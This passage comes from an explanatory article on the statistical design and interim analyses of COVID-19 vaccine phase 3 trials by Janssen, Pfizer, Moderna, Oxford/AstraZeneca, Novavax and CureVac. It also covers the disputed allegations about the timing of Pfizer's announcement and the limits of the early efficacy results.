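Janssen's design, with a check after every case from the 20th onward, has a type I error rate of 2.4% and a power of 86.2% at a VE of 60%. Pfizer's design had almost the same power with five looks and a maximum of 164 cases. The two companies' limits on vaccine cases were also nearly the same. Both allowed 15, 25 and 35 vaccine cases at totals of 62, 92 and 120, although Janssen derived its limits from a likelihood ratio and Pfizer from a posterior probability.

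Janssen could not declare success on the boundary alone. It would not start checking until the trial had at least:

- 42 cases that began 28 days or more after vaccination
- 6 such cases among people aged 60 or over
- 5 such cases that were severe

After that, the vaccine had to cross the boundary on the same date for two endpoints, cases from day 14 and cases from day 28, with an estimated VE of at least 50% on both. There also had to be at least five severe cases in the placebo arm and an estimated VE of at least 50% against severe disease, again on both endpoints. If these conditions were met before half the participants had eight weeks of follow-up, Janssen would repeat the analysis once half of them did.

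Because the vaccine had to pass on both endpoints, the second could only lower the chance of a false success. The same is true of the other conditions, though they cause delay and some loss of power. The condition on severe disease guarded against a plainly bad result, but meeting it was fairly weak evidence of protection. With seven severe cases, the vaccine would pass if no more than two were in the vaccine arm, and a vaccine that did nothing against severe disease would pass 23% of the time.

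Janssen's rules made it hard to stop the trial for lack of efficacy but easy to raise an alarm about harm. The trial would stop for lack of efficacy only if the 95% confidence interval for VE lay entirely below 40%. At 32 cases, that required at least 18 in the vaccine arm, whereas Pfizer could stop at 15. For harm, the statisticians would test after every severe case from the fifth onward, each time at the 5% level with no correction for repeated testing. If the vaccine has no effect on severe disease, the chance of a false alarm passes 5% by the eighth case. Accepting more false alarms was sensible, because a false alarm meant an urgent meeting of the monitoring board, while a missed signal could have meant thousands more injections of a vaccine that made the disease worse.

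### Planning by simulation

The trial had to meet so many conditions that it was hard to predict when it would finish. A vaccine might cross the efficacy boundary in week 12, but the trial might then have to continue for two months until a fifth severe case occurred. Slides by Janssen's COVID-19 team, *Statistical Considerations Underlying a COVID-19 Vaccine Phase 3 design* (2021), describe how the statisticians simulated the trial to estimate how quickly it could show efficacy at different sizes, and which requirement was likely to delay it.

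Janssen initially assumed that 1.4% of unvaccinated participants a year would have moderate or severe COVID-19, with the rate falling after three months. At that rate, a trial of 60,000 participants would have about a 90% chance of an efficacy signal within eight months if the vaccine's efficacy was 60%. As the trial ran, Janssen updated its simulations with the total number of cases, without knowing how many were in each arm. By late 2020, epidemic models were predicting rates of 3.8% to 6.3% a year. The updated simulations showed that the trial would probably have enough cases by the time half the participants had eight weeks of follow-up, so Janssen cut the recruitment target to about 40,000 people.

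Simulation also showed how a working trial differed from the theory of Wald's test. In theory, the statistician checks the boundary after each infection, but the central laboratory confirmed infections in batches, and a mild case could become severe a week later. Janssen chose to check at least once a week, using cases whose severity had been settled or that had reached their fifteenth day.

It also had rules for what to do if the total passed 154 cases. If this happened after checks had begun, the statisticians would extend the boundary to the new total and spread the unused error rate over the extra cases. If it happened before the minimum conditions were met, they would run one test at the full 2.5% error rate, since they would have used none of it.

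*Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives 468 cases for Janssen's first report, three times the planned maximum, so a shortage of cases did not delay the trial. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that in the full results, VE was 66.9% from day 14 (95% interval 59.0% to 73.4%) and 66.1% from day 28 (55.0% to 74.8%). Against severe disease, it was 76.7% from day 14 and 85.4% from day 28, with wider intervals that both began above 54%.

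### Novavax, AstraZeneca and the missed looks

Novavax planned an interim analysis at 72 cases and a final analysis at 144. AstraZeneca planned an interim analysis at 75 and a final analysis at 150. Both companies gave the vaccine to two people for every one on placebo, so their cases split between the arms differently from Moderna's. If VE is 30%, the expected share of cases in the vaccine arm is 41% in a trial with equal arms and 58% in a two-to-one trial. Novavax had 14 vaccine cases and 63 placebo cases, or 18% in the vaccine arm. AstraZeneca's first announcement, which used earlier data than the 190 cases in the table, led to a public dispute with its monitoring board.

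Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen all had many more cases than planned when they analysed their data. Some trials missed an interim analysis altogether. The developers of a nasal spray vaccine had scheduled one at 75 cases, but an unexpected surge took the trial past its final target of 150 before they could do it (*Safety and efficacy of the intranasal spray SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dNS1-RBD*). In a fast-growing epidemic, a rule that gives a valid stopping boundary at any number of cases, such as a spending function, matters more than the number of analyses planned.

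### CureVac's disappointing answer

CureVac announced its interim result on 16 June 2021. The estimated VE was 47%, based on 134 cases, and the trial had not met its criterion for success. With that many cases, an estimate of 47% has a lower limit of roughly 25%, too low to rule out a VE of 30%.

The final analysis had 228 cases, 83 in the vaccine arm and 145 in the placebo arm. Because the vaccine arm had more follow-up, these counts give a VE of 48.2%. The estimate had barely moved, but the extra cases narrowed the interval and raised its lower limit to about 31%, so the vaccine now passed the statistical test against 30%. It would still have failed FDA's standard because the estimate was below 50%. The rule about the estimate made no difference for the other vaccines, but it was meant to catch fairly convincing evidence of a modest effect, like CureVac's result.

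Some of the subgroup results looked better, such as a VE of about 53% among people aged 18 to 60 (*Optimization of non-coding regions for a non-modified mRNA COVID-19 vaccine*). Among people over 60, the trial did not meet its statistical criteria (*Shooting at a Moving Target*). A company that could choose its main population after seeing these figures could have reported a VE above the 50% threshold.

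The definition of a case made an even larger difference. *A third dose of the unmodified COVID-19 mRNA vaccine CVnCoV* reports a VE of 70.7% against moderate to severe illness, compared with 48.2% against illness of any severity. Janssen's main result, about 66%, counted only moderate and severe cases, so it is not comparable to CureVac's 48.2%. On the closest matching outcome, CureVac's estimate was higher. That does not show CureVac had the better vaccine, because its estimate rested on far fewer cases and the two companies defined "moderate" differently.

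### What could readers compare?

The US government tried to reduce this problem in the trials it supported. Moderna, Janssen, AstraZeneca and Novavax worked with the same research network and harmonised their protocols, including the main endpoints. Pfizer ran its trial outside the network.

One benefit was that researchers could combine the data. Fisher, Kee and colleagues (2024), in *SARS-CoV-2 Viral Load in the Nasopharynx at Time of First Infection*, pooled 1,667 placebo recipients from the four trials to see whether people with more virus in the nose at diagnosis had worse disease. They found no association. Novavax contributed only 60 of those people and AstraZeneca 97, too few to conclude much from either trial alone.

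Their analysis also shows the limits of harmonising. The trial a person had joined was more strongly associated with the amount of virus than any other factor they examined. After adjustment for age, country, variant and other differences, Moderna's participants had about 3.5 times as much virus as Janssen's. The trials used different laboratories and tests, and Janssen's participants swabbed themselves at home while Moderna's went to a clinic, so differences in measurement may explain at least part of the gap.

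The trials also dated the start of an illness differently. Janssen used the first symptoms, AstraZeneca the first positive test, Novavax the earlier of the two and Moderna the later. Suppose a participant develops a cough and a fever 13 days after the last injection and tests positive two days later. Moderna would count the case, because day 15 falls after its 14-day cut-off, but Janssen would not, because it would use day 13. A sore throat with a positive test was enough for Pfizer but not for Moderna, which required a second symptom unless the first was respiratory, such as a cough.

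These differences probably shift VE by a few percentage points at most. Differences in time and place are harder to adjust for. Moderna's trial ran only in the United States, and at least 73% of the placebo cases that Fisher and colleagues studied from that trial involved the original virus. The figure was 41% for Janssen, which recruited in eight countries, and 22% for Novavax. Because later trials tested vaccines against a different mix of variants, the gap between Moderna's 94% and Novavax's 90% is almost no evidence of which vaccine was better.

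Only a trial that randomised people between the two vaccines could settle that, and it would have to be very large. Researchers would need about 160 cases among vaccinated people to tell a VE of 94% from one of 90% with the usual error rate and power. Even at the high illness rate in Pfizer's trial, that would take around 28,000 person-years of follow-up.

The same monitoring board judged Moderna's data in November and AstraZeneca's the following March, so neither company could benefit from a more lenient committee. Board members could also check whether a rare illness in one trial's vaccine group was unusual by looking at the placebo groups of the other trials. Sharing a board did not make the efficacy estimates comparable, however, and any blind spot in the board would affect every trial it oversaw.

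### Should the trials have shared one error rate?

Each trial had up to a 2.5% chance of passing a vaccine whose VE was only 30%. If all six vaccines, including Pfizer's, had been that weak, the chance that at least one would pass was

1 − 0.975⁶ ≈ 14%

A simple joint correction would divide 2.5% by six and test each vaccine at about 0.42%. To keep 90% power at a VE of 60%, a trial with a single analysis would then need about 240 cases instead of 164. Each company would have to wait longer because its competitors were also running trials, and the wait would grow whenever another company started one.

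Regulators don't ask for this, and I think they are right. They license vaccines one at a time, and a person deciding whether to take Moderna's vaccine wants to know the chance that Moderna's result is wrong, which doesn't depend on Novavax's trial. More trials produce more false successes, but also more true ones. Suppose four in ten candidates have a VE of 60% and the rest have a VE of 30%. Ten candidates will produce on average 3.6 true successes and 0.15 false ones, so 4% of the successes are false. A hundred candidates will produce ten times as many of each, so the share is still 4%. It rises only if the additional candidates are worse than the earlier ones.

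A correction is necessary when someone makes a single claim that any one of the trials could support. If a company ran six trials of the same vaccine and announced success when any one of them passed, its error rate would be 14%. If a government bought only the best-looking of six vaccines, the estimate for that vaccine would be too high, as described earlier, and a stricter error rate would not fix it.

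In 2020 and 2021, the choice between significance thresholds of 2.5% and 0.42% would have affected only CureVac's result. Its final estimate was about 2.2 standard errors above a VE of 30%, a p-value of roughly 1.5%, which falls between the two thresholds. The final estimates for the other five vaccines were all more than six standard errors above 30%.

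## Did mid-trial changes to the plans weaken error control?

A plan's type I error rate holds only if the trial follows the plan, and several COVID-19 trials did not follow theirs exactly. Pfizer dropped its first interim analysis and added 14,000 participants. Oxford gave some volunteers half the intended dose, and AstraZeneca announced US results that the trial's monitoring board considered out of date.

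To judge changes like these, we need to know whether the people who made them could have known the results by arm, and whether the new rule still keeps the type I error rate within its limit. Even a fully blinded team could exceed the limit by adding interim analyses without tightening the boundaries. A team that has seen the results can choose whichever of several valid rules gives a success, so it would need a method that allows for such choices, like the combination tests described earlier.

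### Pfizer's missing first look

Pfizer's plan to look at the data after 32 cases drew objections from early on. According to The New York Times' *Politics, Science and the Remarkable Race for a Coronavirus Vaccine* (2020), FDA staff warned the company that they were very unlikely to authorise a vaccine on so little data, and outside experts complained that Pfizer would look too early and too often. Ugur Sahin, BioNTech's chief executive, told the journal Science that the companies had assumed the virus would spread slowly. He thought it would be wrong to wait months for another 30 cases if the vaccine looked excellent at 32.

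By late October, the trial was collecting ten or more cases a day instead of one or two, so it would reach 62 cases soon after 32. The analysis at 32 cases now had little benefit, and it put a mediocre vaccine at risk. According to the plan, a vaccine with 50% efficacy had a 7.8% chance of reaching the futility boundary at that analysis.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, writes that the company can't apply for authorisation before the third week of November |
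| 27 October | Bourla says the trial has not reached 32 cases |
| 29 October | Pfizer asks the FDA to approve a protocol without the 32-case look |
| 3 November | US election day; FDA agrees that day or the next |
| 4 November | Pfizer resumes testing swabs |
| 8 November | The monitoring committee reviews 94 cases |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce a VE above 90% |

While Pfizer waited for the FDA, it stored swabs from participants with suspected COVID-19 instead of testing them. Only test-confirmed cases counted, so the company could not reach 32 cases while the swabs were in storage. According to Science, if Pfizer had reached 32 under the old protocol, it would have had to report the result to the FDA, and securities law might have forced it to tell investors too.

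The published accounts differ slightly on the dates. Science reports that the trial reached 62 cases on 3 November, while The New York Times reports that testing resumed on 4 November. Pfizer could not have known the confirmed total before it tested the stored swabs, so 3 November may be when suspected cases reached 62. The trial had 94 cases by the time Pfizer asked the committee for a result.

Pfizer had already written the new rule into the third version of the *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan*, approved on the evening of 2 November. That version attributes the missing look to "operational reasons" and leaves every success threshold unchanged. It calls for the next analysis after "at least" 62 cases, so the plan allowed a first look at 94 cases.

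### Why the delay left the test valid

If a trial drops a look and keeps the other boundaries, any result that passes at a later look would also have passed under the old plan. The change removes only the successes that would have occurred at the dropped look and at no other. Under the original plan, a vaccine with a VE of 30% had about a 0.6% chance of passing at 32 cases, and roughly a quarter of the trials that passed there would have passed again later. Removing that look therefore lowers the type I error rate from about 2.2% to about 1.8%, even if the company ignores the futility rule.

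Pfizer also chose when to hold the first look, which could have been a problem if it had known how the cases split between the arms. It knew only the total. For a single look at a total of *N* cases, where *c*(*n*) is the most vaccine cases allowed out of *n*,

P(false success) = Σ P(*N* = *n*) × P(at most *c*(*n*) of *n* cases in the vaccine arm | VE = 30%)

Each term in the sum uses the ordinary binomial probability for that number of cases. If none of those probabilities exceeds 2.5%, their average can't either, regardless of why the company stopped at 32, 62 or 94 cases. With several looks, the same reasoning applies to the whole schedule.

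A sponsor that sees fewer total cases than expected may guess that the vaccine works. This doesn't bias the test, because at any given vaccine efficacy the total doesn't help predict how the cases split between the vaccine and placebo groups.

Now suppose the sponsor knows that 16 of the first 62 cases are in the vaccine arm, one too many to pass. It could delay the analysis on some pretext and wait for two more cases. If both fall in the placebo arm, which happens 35% of the time at a VE of 30%, the count is 16 out of 64, which is enough to pass. If they don't, it can wait a little longer. This amounts to adding unplanned looks and reporting only one that passes.

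Pfizer's defence therefore depends on the results having been kept from its executives. The statistician who gave Bourla the news on 8 November was a Pfizer employee, but The New York Times describes him as walled off from the rest of the company. Executives might have guessed which arm some participants were in from side effects such as fever, though there is no evidence that anyone tried. Guessing would hardly have helped them, because with 4 vaccine cases against a limit of 26, the trial would have passed on any date they chose.

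Storing the swabs could also have made some infections undetectable. But the laboratory handled swabs from both arms alike, so this would have reduced the number of cases the trial detected without favouring the vaccine.

### Was the result delayed past the election?

On the evening of 9 November, Donald Trump claimed in a series of tweets that Pfizer and the FDA had deliberately held back the good news until after the election. Pfizer said it had based the timing on science alone. *Trump Baselessly Alleges COVID-19 Vaccine Announcement Was Delayed* (2020) found that he had offered no evidence. Sahin and Kathrin Jansen, who led Pfizer's vaccine research, both told Science that politics had not affected the timing.

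Whatever the reason for the change in plan, it probably delayed the announcement. The trial collected 76 cases in the ten days after 4 November. At that pace, the last 62 of the 94 cases would have taken about eight days, so the 32nd participant had probably fallen ill by 27 October. In November, Pfizer needed about four days to test its swabs and convene the committee, so under the old plan it could have had a result around the start of November. A vaccine with a VE of 95% would almost certainly have passed.

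This is consistent with Bourla's statement of 27 October that the trial had not reached 32 cases. As Science points out, the companies may have had that many before the election without knowing it, because they did not test every swab immediately.

The allegation returned in 2025 with a named source, Philip Dormitzer, who had helped lead Pfizer's vaccine research in 2020 and then moved to its rival GSK. Fierce Pharma's *GSK tip claiming Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine results during 2020 election* reports that, soon after Trump's second election victory, GSK told federal prosecutors in New York about conversations among its employees. The Wall Street Journal first reported this in March 2025, and the US House Judiciary Committee opened an inquiry.

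According to GSK, Dormitzer said that the three most senior people in Pfizer's research division had been involved in deliberately slowing down testing so that it would not finish before the election. He allegedly told a human resources representative, "Let's just say it wasn't a coincidence, the timing of the vaccine" (CNN, 2025). According to a House Judiciary Committee letter (2025), GSK understood him to mean that Pfizer had slowed the results down before it had to disclose them, not that it had hidden finished ones.

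Dormitzer denies this. He told Reuters that he and his colleagues had done everything they could to get authorisation as soon as possible, as Aboulenein and Erman report. A Pfizer spokesperson said that science had driven the vaccine's development, with guidance from the FDA, and called theories to the contrary "simply untrue". In June 2025 the committee subpoenaed Dormitzer for documents and a deposition on 22 July. A week before that date, he sent the committee a letter calling the allegation a "false conspiracy theory". Bloomberg Law obtained a copy (*Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data*, 2025). Neither the committee nor the prosecutors appear to have announced a finding since.

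In July 2026 a Senate committee chairman released diaries that Anthony Fauci kept when he was the government's best-known infectious disease scientist. Schaper's *Diary Reveals Fauci Slow-Played Vaccine Rollout To Damage Trump* presents them as proof of a plot to delay the vaccine. The only entry it quotes about Pfizer's announcement is hearsay from a Democratic health adviser, who told Fauci that Trump had phoned the head of the FDA, and that Trump had said the health secretary blamed the FDA head for holding up the news. An entry from 29 October is about two antibody drugs, though Schaper describes it as pressure to take more time over a vaccine. Neither entry shows why Pfizer changed its protocol.

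The undisputed facts fit both accounts. Pfizer slowed testing before it had a result to disclose, as GSK says Dormitzer described, and it told reporters so within days of the announcement. It also had a good reason, because the FDA had been asking for more cases and they were now arriving quickly. But the FDA had raised its objection before late October, and Pfizer acted on it only when the 32nd case was close. Dormitzer reportedly told GSK that Bourla, the chief executive, was unaware of the delay, whereas The New York Times reports that Bourla himself pushed back the schedule because he feared the results would not convince regulators.

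A delay meant to hurt a president has the same effect on the type I error rate as a delay for any other reason, provided that whoever orders it doesn't know the results by arm. The motive still matters for public trust and perhaps for the law. Pfizer's delay probably didn't hold up vaccinations. The FDA wanted a median of two months' follow-up, which the trial could not reach before the third week of November, and Pfizer applied on 20 November.

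### Fourteen thousand more participants

Pfizer had planned for 30,000 participants but enlarged the trial to about 44,000 in September 2020, largely because it had recruited too few people from minority groups. Eric Topol, a clinical trial expert, estimated that the expansion cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Moderna had the same problem but less money. On 25 August, the scientific head of Operation Warp Speed told it to slow recruitment until it had enrolled more Black and Hispanic volunteers, which risked a delay of up to three weeks.

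In many trials, enlarging the sample partway through is a well-known way to get a false positive. Suppose a trial of a useless treatment ends with a z-score between 1.5 and 1.96, just short of significance. The researchers add 47% more participants (the same proportion that Pfizer added) and test again with a threshold of 1.96. If they do this whenever the first result falls in that range, the type I error rate rises from 2.5% to about 3.2%.

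Pfizer's enlargement had no such effect. The company did not know the results by arm, and the final test still used 164 cases. If both arms grow by a factor *k*, the probability that a new case is in the vaccine arm becomes

θ = *kT*₁λ₁ ÷ (*kT*₁λ₁ + *kT*₀λ₀)

and *k* cancels. The extra participants change how fast cases arrive, not how they split. The new volunteers may respond differently to the vaccine, which would change the average VE that the trial estimates. But if VE is no higher than 30% in any group, it is no higher than 30% in the mixture, and the error rate stays within its limit.

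The larger trial reached its case count sooner but took longer to reach the safety minimum, a median follow-up of two months. Pfizer now had to wait until the 22,000th participant, instead of the 15,000th, had been followed for two months. It was recruiting nearly 4,000 people a week on average, so the enlargement probably delayed the safety minimum by one or two weeks.

### Oxford's half dose

Oxford's change followed a dosing mistake. When its UK phase 2/3 trial opened in late May 2020, two methods gave different concentrations for a new batch of vaccine. The researchers relied on the higher reading, which was wrong because an ingredient had interfered with the measurement, and so gave volunteers about half the intended dose. They noticed the error when side effects were milder than expected. In early June, with the regulator's agreement, they amended the protocol to keep these volunteers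 as a separate group and gave later volunteers the full dose. The half-dose group received a full second dose.

Nobody could have chosen this change for its effect on efficacy, because the trial had barely started. The group then wrote its plan for pooling the UK and Brazilian trials while they were running, but finalised it before seeing results by arm. The plan put both dosing regimens in the main analysis and set the null value at a VE of 20%, lower than the 30% used in the company-run trials. These are the results that the group published in December:

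| Regimen | Vaccine cases | Control cases | VE | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full doses | 27 of 4,440 | 71 of 4,455 | 62.1% | 41.0% to 75.7% |
| Half dose, then full dose | 3 of 1,367 | 30 of 1,374 | 90.0% | 67.4% to 97.0% |
| Both | 30 of 5,807 | 101 of 5,829 | 70.4% | 54.8% to 80.6% |

The last row uses a 95.8% interval, slightly wider than usual to allow for a later analysis. The vaccine passed easily, and it would have passed on the full-dose results alone, even against a null value of 30%. The dosing error therefore did not produce a false claim that the vaccine worked.

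It did make the headline figure hard to interpret. The 70.4% figure is an average of two regimens, weighted by how many people had received the half dose before someone noticed, so it is not the efficacy of either one. With twice as many people in the half-dose group and the same illness rates, the pooled estimate would have been about 75%.

The 90% figure was the least reliable, though it attracted the most attention. Researchers had fixed the comparison of the two regimens before unblinding, but they had not randomised people between the regimens or planned the trial to test whether a smaller first dose was better. If true VE had been 70% under both regimens, the chance of finding 3 or fewer of the 33 half-dose cases in the vaccine arm would have been about 1 in 28. Readers could also compare age groups, countries and gaps between doses, so one striking result was not very surprising.

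The groups differed in more than dose. Everyone in the half-dose group was 55 or younger and lived in the UK, and nearly all had waited at least eight weeks for the second injection, whereas most people in Brazil had it within six weeks. On 30 December, UK regulators authorised the regimen of two full doses but not the half-dose regimen.

The half-dose estimate fell as the Oxford trials recorded more cases. By February 2021, with 332 cases, VE was 80.7% for the half-dose regimen and 63.1% for two full doses. Among people who had two full doses, VE was 81.3% when the doses were at least 12 weeks apart and 55.1% when they were less than six weeks apart. This suggests that the longer gap explained most of the half dose's apparent advantage. But the researchers had not randomised the gap either, and the later US trial found a VE of about 74% with only four weeks between doses, so the effect of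 the gap is less certain than it appears from the February figures.

### AstraZeneca and its monitoring board

AstraZeneca hoped that its US-led trial, with a single regimen and over 32,000 participants, would settle the matter. On 22 March 2021, it announced a vaccine efficacy of 79%, based on 141 cases up to 17 February. Shortly after midnight that night, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases said in a statement that the trial's monitoring board was concerned the company might have used outdated information.

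In a letter to AstraZeneca and government officials, the board complained that the company had released the most favourable figures instead of the most recent and complete ones. The board had seen later data showing VE between 69% and 74%. AstraZeneca replied that its figure came from a prespecified interim analysis with a fixed cut-off date. It published an update two days later.

| Report | Cases | VE |
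|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2021 | 141 | 79% |
| 25 March 2021 | 190 | 76% |
| September 2021, journal article | 203 | 74.0% |

All three estimates were far above the null value of 30%. The 95% interval for the March update was 68% to 82%, so the dispute did not affect whether the vaccine had passed. The company could defend each figure as a correct analysis of the data it covered.

The objection was to AstraZeneca's choice of which result to announce. By the time it announced the 141-case result, enough cases had accrued for the planned final analysis. The 49 cases added between the first two reports imply a vaccine efficacy of roughly 65%. With so few cases, chance could explain most of the drop from 79%, but readers of the first announcement could not know that less favourable data already existed. Pfizer also announced an interim result first, but its final figure followed nine days later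 and was almost the same.

A statistical boundary limits how often a trial wrongly passes, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing which of several passing results to publish. AstraZeneca's plan could have prevented this by requiring any announcement to include all cases confirmed up to a stated number of days before it.

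## What did the early results leave unknown?

Even a trial that follows its plan exactly answers only the question in the plan. Pfizer's type I error rate applied to one main claim, that VE against symptomatic, test-confirmed COVID-19 was above 30% from a week after the second dose. The evidence covered about two months at most. Pfizer said when it announced its 94-case result that the trial would continue to 164 cases to measure other outcomes. But 70 more cases could not show how long protection lasted, and they gave little information about infection without symptoms, severe disease, or small groups such as people over 75.

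### Did the trials count the wrong cases?

On 21 October 2020, Peter Doshi, an associate editor at the BMJ, published the best-known criticism, *Will covid-19 vaccines save lives?* (Doshi, 2020). He pointed out that the trials were not designed to detect a reduction in hospital admissions or deaths, or to find out whether the vaccines stopped transmission. In the Pfizer and Moderna trials, a cough and a positive test were enough to count as a case. Even Paul Offit, a member of the FDA's vaccine advisory committee, had misunderstood this and agreed in an interview that only moderate to severe illness counted.

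Companies and regulators replied mainly that a trial designed to measure severe disease would have to be much larger. Early US data suggested that 3.4% of people with symptomatic COVID-19 went to hospital, so a trial that ended at 164 cases would include five or six admissions. To collect 164 admissions, it would need about 4,800 cases. Tal Zaks, Moderna's chief medical officer, told Doshi that "too many would die waiting for the results". The FDA would have accepted severe disease as the main endpoint but did not require it. According to the FDA transcript, Philip Krause, the FDA official quoted earlier, told the advisory committee on 22 October that such a trial might have to be almost ten times as big. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction* (2020) to Doshi's article, Stephen Evans of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine put the number of participants in the hundreds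 of thousands.

These estimates are reasonable for a moderately effective vaccine, but a trial of a very effective one needs far fewer severe cases. If VE against severe disease were only 30%, the chance that seven severe cases would all fall in the placebo arm would be 2.4%, so a trial with all seven in that arm would pass a single test at the usual error rate.

The table shows the severe cases in the two trials, counted from the first dose for Pfizer and from two weeks after the second dose for Moderna. The intervals for November 2020 are exact binomial calculations from the published counts.

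| Analysis | Vaccine | Placebo | VE against severe disease (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, November 2020 | 1 | 9 | 89% (20% to 99.7%) |
| Moderna, first analysis, November 2020 | 0 | 11 | 100% (60% to 100%) |
| Moderna, second analysis, November 2020 | 0 | 30 | 100% (87% to 100%) |
| Pfizer, March 2021 | 1 | 30 | 96.7% (80.3% to 99.9%) |
| Moderna, end of blinded phase | 2 | 106 | 98.2% (92.8% to 99.6%) |

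The March figures come from Pfizer and BioNTech's *Interim Report* (2021), and the last row comes from *Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine at Completion of Blinded Phase*. Moderna's second analysis was already convincing, but Pfizer's first result was weak because only four of its ten severe cases began at least a week after the second dose, one in the vaccine arm and three in the placebo arm.

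Doshi was therefore right about the design but too pessimistic about what the trials would show. The results were clearer than he expected partly because of luck. If efficacy against severe disease had been 60%, Moderna's trial would have had about 12 severe cases in the vaccine arm and 30 in the placebo arm, and the confidence interval would have run from roughly 22% to 80%.

In slides for the FDA's advisers, Doshi also objected to the definition of "severe". A blood oxygen level of 93% or lower was enough for a case to count as severe, but about one in 20 healthy people over 65 has a level of 92% or lower, so a mild case in such a person could qualify. Pfizer and BioNTech later repeated the analysis with a definition based on hospital admission, intensive care, ventilation or death. From a week after the second dose, they found no such cases in the vaccine arm and 32 in the placebo arm,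 so the loose definition had not created the result.

The trial did not show whether the vaccine saved lives. Before participants learned which injection they had received, 15 people in the vaccine arm and 14 in the placebo arm had died from any cause. Those numbers are compatible with the vaccine either halving or doubling the death rate.

### Could cases stand in for deaths?

Evans and Krause also defended the endpoint as a guide to the outcomes people cared about most. Evans argued that nobody can die of COVID-19 without first being infected, so a vaccine that prevents infection should also prevent death. Krause said that no known vaccine worked against mild disease without working better against severe disease.

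Michael Kurilla, a member of the advisory committee, answered that many people at high risk respond poorly to vaccines. This objection is stronger, because a vaccine that prevents most cases may still not protect the people most likely to die. Suppose frail people account for 10% of cases and 80% of deaths, and a vaccine does not work in frail people but is 95% effective in everyone else. The trial would report a VE of about 86%, but the vaccine would prevent only 19% of deaths.

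The first results could not rule this out. Pfizer's final analysis in November 2020 included only five cases among people aged 75 or over, all in the placebo arm. That gives an estimated VE of 100%, but the interval extends below zero. By March 2021, the estimates were 96.2% for this age group and 91.8% for people aged 65 or over who had a condition that put them at risk, so Kurilla's worry did not come true for the older people in the trial.

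Longer follow-up could not answer questions about pregnant women or people with weakened immune systems. Doshi noted that all the trials excluded both groups, so researchers had to study them separately.

### Were about 100 cases enough?

Eric Topol, a clinical trial expert, objected that the number of cases was too small. He asked whether companies were really going to vaccinate tens of millions of people on the basis of "100 events".

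| Trial | First analysis | Last blinded analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 94 cases: 95.5% | 927 cases: 91.3% |
| Moderna | 95 cases: 94.5% | 799 cases: 93.2% |

About 100 cases were enough to answer the question the trials were designed to answer. Pfizer's estimate later fell by about four percentage points because the later analysis included months in which the vaccine protected people less well. The drop was not caused by the bias described earlier, which comes from stopping a trial on a lucky result. In the larger data set, VE during the first two months was 96.2%, slightly higher than the early estimate.

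Topol would have made a stronger argument if he had objected to the length of follow-up. In November 2020, Pfizer's trial was adding more than seven cases a day, so waiting for 100 more cases would have extended it by only two weeks.

### Infection and transmission

Some members of the advisory committee wanted the trials to track asymptomatic infection because infected people can spread the virus. Zaks told Doshi that measuring transmission was impractical because Moderna would have to swab people twice a week for very long periods. Krause said infection might become a feasible endpoint with more work but that the science was not ready.

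The trials did take occasional blood samples, which can reveal a past infection that caused no symptoms. Stephanie Schrag of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned the committee that these samples were too far apart to show much and would be hard to interpret. She said policy would depend on whether a vaccine blocks transmission. If it does, vaccinating people who have many contacts also protects those contacts. If it only prevents severe illness, it makes more sense to vaccinate people at high risk first.

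By the end of its blinded phase, Moderna's trial had found 214 infections without symptoms in the vaccine arm and 498 in the placebo arm, a VE of 63.0%. Adding the 55 and 744 cases with symptoms gives a VE of very roughly 78% against any infection. The vaccine clearly prevented many infections, though it was better at preventing illness. The trial did not measure how often vaccinated people who became infected passed the virus on, so Doshi's criticism holds for transmission.

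### How fast did protection fade?

At the October meeting, Amanda Cohn, a CDC official on the committee, worried that two months of data might overestimate efficacy because researchers very rarely measure it so soon after vaccination. Stanley Perlman, another member, pointed out that immunity to common cold coronaviruses wanes between six and twelve months after infection. The committee agreed on a minimum of two months of follow-up and recommended longer if feasible, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes 161st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2020).

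Cohn was right. Pfizer and BioNTech's report divides the blinded follow-up into periods:

| Time since second dose | VE | Risk as a share of the placebo group's |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days to 2 months | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| 2 to 4 months | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| 4 months or more | 83.7% | 16.3% |

As efficacy fell from 96% to 84%, a vaccinated person's risk relative to an unvaccinated person's more than quadrupled. Neutralising antibodies also declined in the 24 phase 1 volunteers who had received the chosen regimen. Between one and six months after the second dose, their average level fell by about 70% in younger adults and 80% in older ones.

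To measure protection over longer periods and against later variants, researchers had to rely mostly on observational studies, which compare people who chose vaccination with people who did not. *Waning effectiveness of BNT162b2 and ChAdOx1 covid-19 vaccines over six months since* used English health records for about 5.2 million people who had received two doses of the Pfizer or Oxford vaccine and 2.4 million unvaccinated people. Protection faded at a similar rate for both vaccines. Against the Omicron variant, two Pfizer doses were 65.5% effective after two to four weeks and only 8.8% effective after 25 weeks or more, according to the review *COVID-19 Vaccines, Effectiveness, and Immune Responses*. A longer trial in 2020 would have revealed the waning but not the effect of Omicron, which appeared in late 2021.

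### Why the placebo groups disappeared

Arnold Monto, who chaired the October meeting, said one reason to feel comfortable with authorisation after two months was that follow-up would continue. But authorisation gave placebo recipients a reason to leave. The watchdog group POGO reports in *FDA Whitewashes Warnings About Coronavirus Vaccine Trials* that Pfizer had already said it would have an ethical obligation to tell participants about an authorised vaccine and let those on placebo switch to it.

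Krause thought this overstated the duty, because the companies had not promised anyone the vaccine and the average volunteer would not have been among the first to get it. Participants could also protect themselves in other ways. These arguments weakened as supply grew, because a placebo recipient who stayed in the trial would have to go without a vaccine that everyone else could get.

The committee wanted blinded follow-up to last as long as feasible, but Pfizer let participants learn which injection they had received once they became eligible for vaccination locally. By 13 March 2021, about 89% of the original placebo group had received at least one dose of the vaccine. The companies had designed their trials to follow people for two years, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, but half of Moderna's participants had no more than 5.3 months of blinded follow-up. Doshi had also correctly warned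 that this would end the comparison of side effects as well as of efficacy. A side effect that affects one person in 100,000 would probably not have appeared even once among Pfizer's 22,000 vaccinated participants, so trials of this size could not have detected it on any schedule.

### What a blinded crossover can recover

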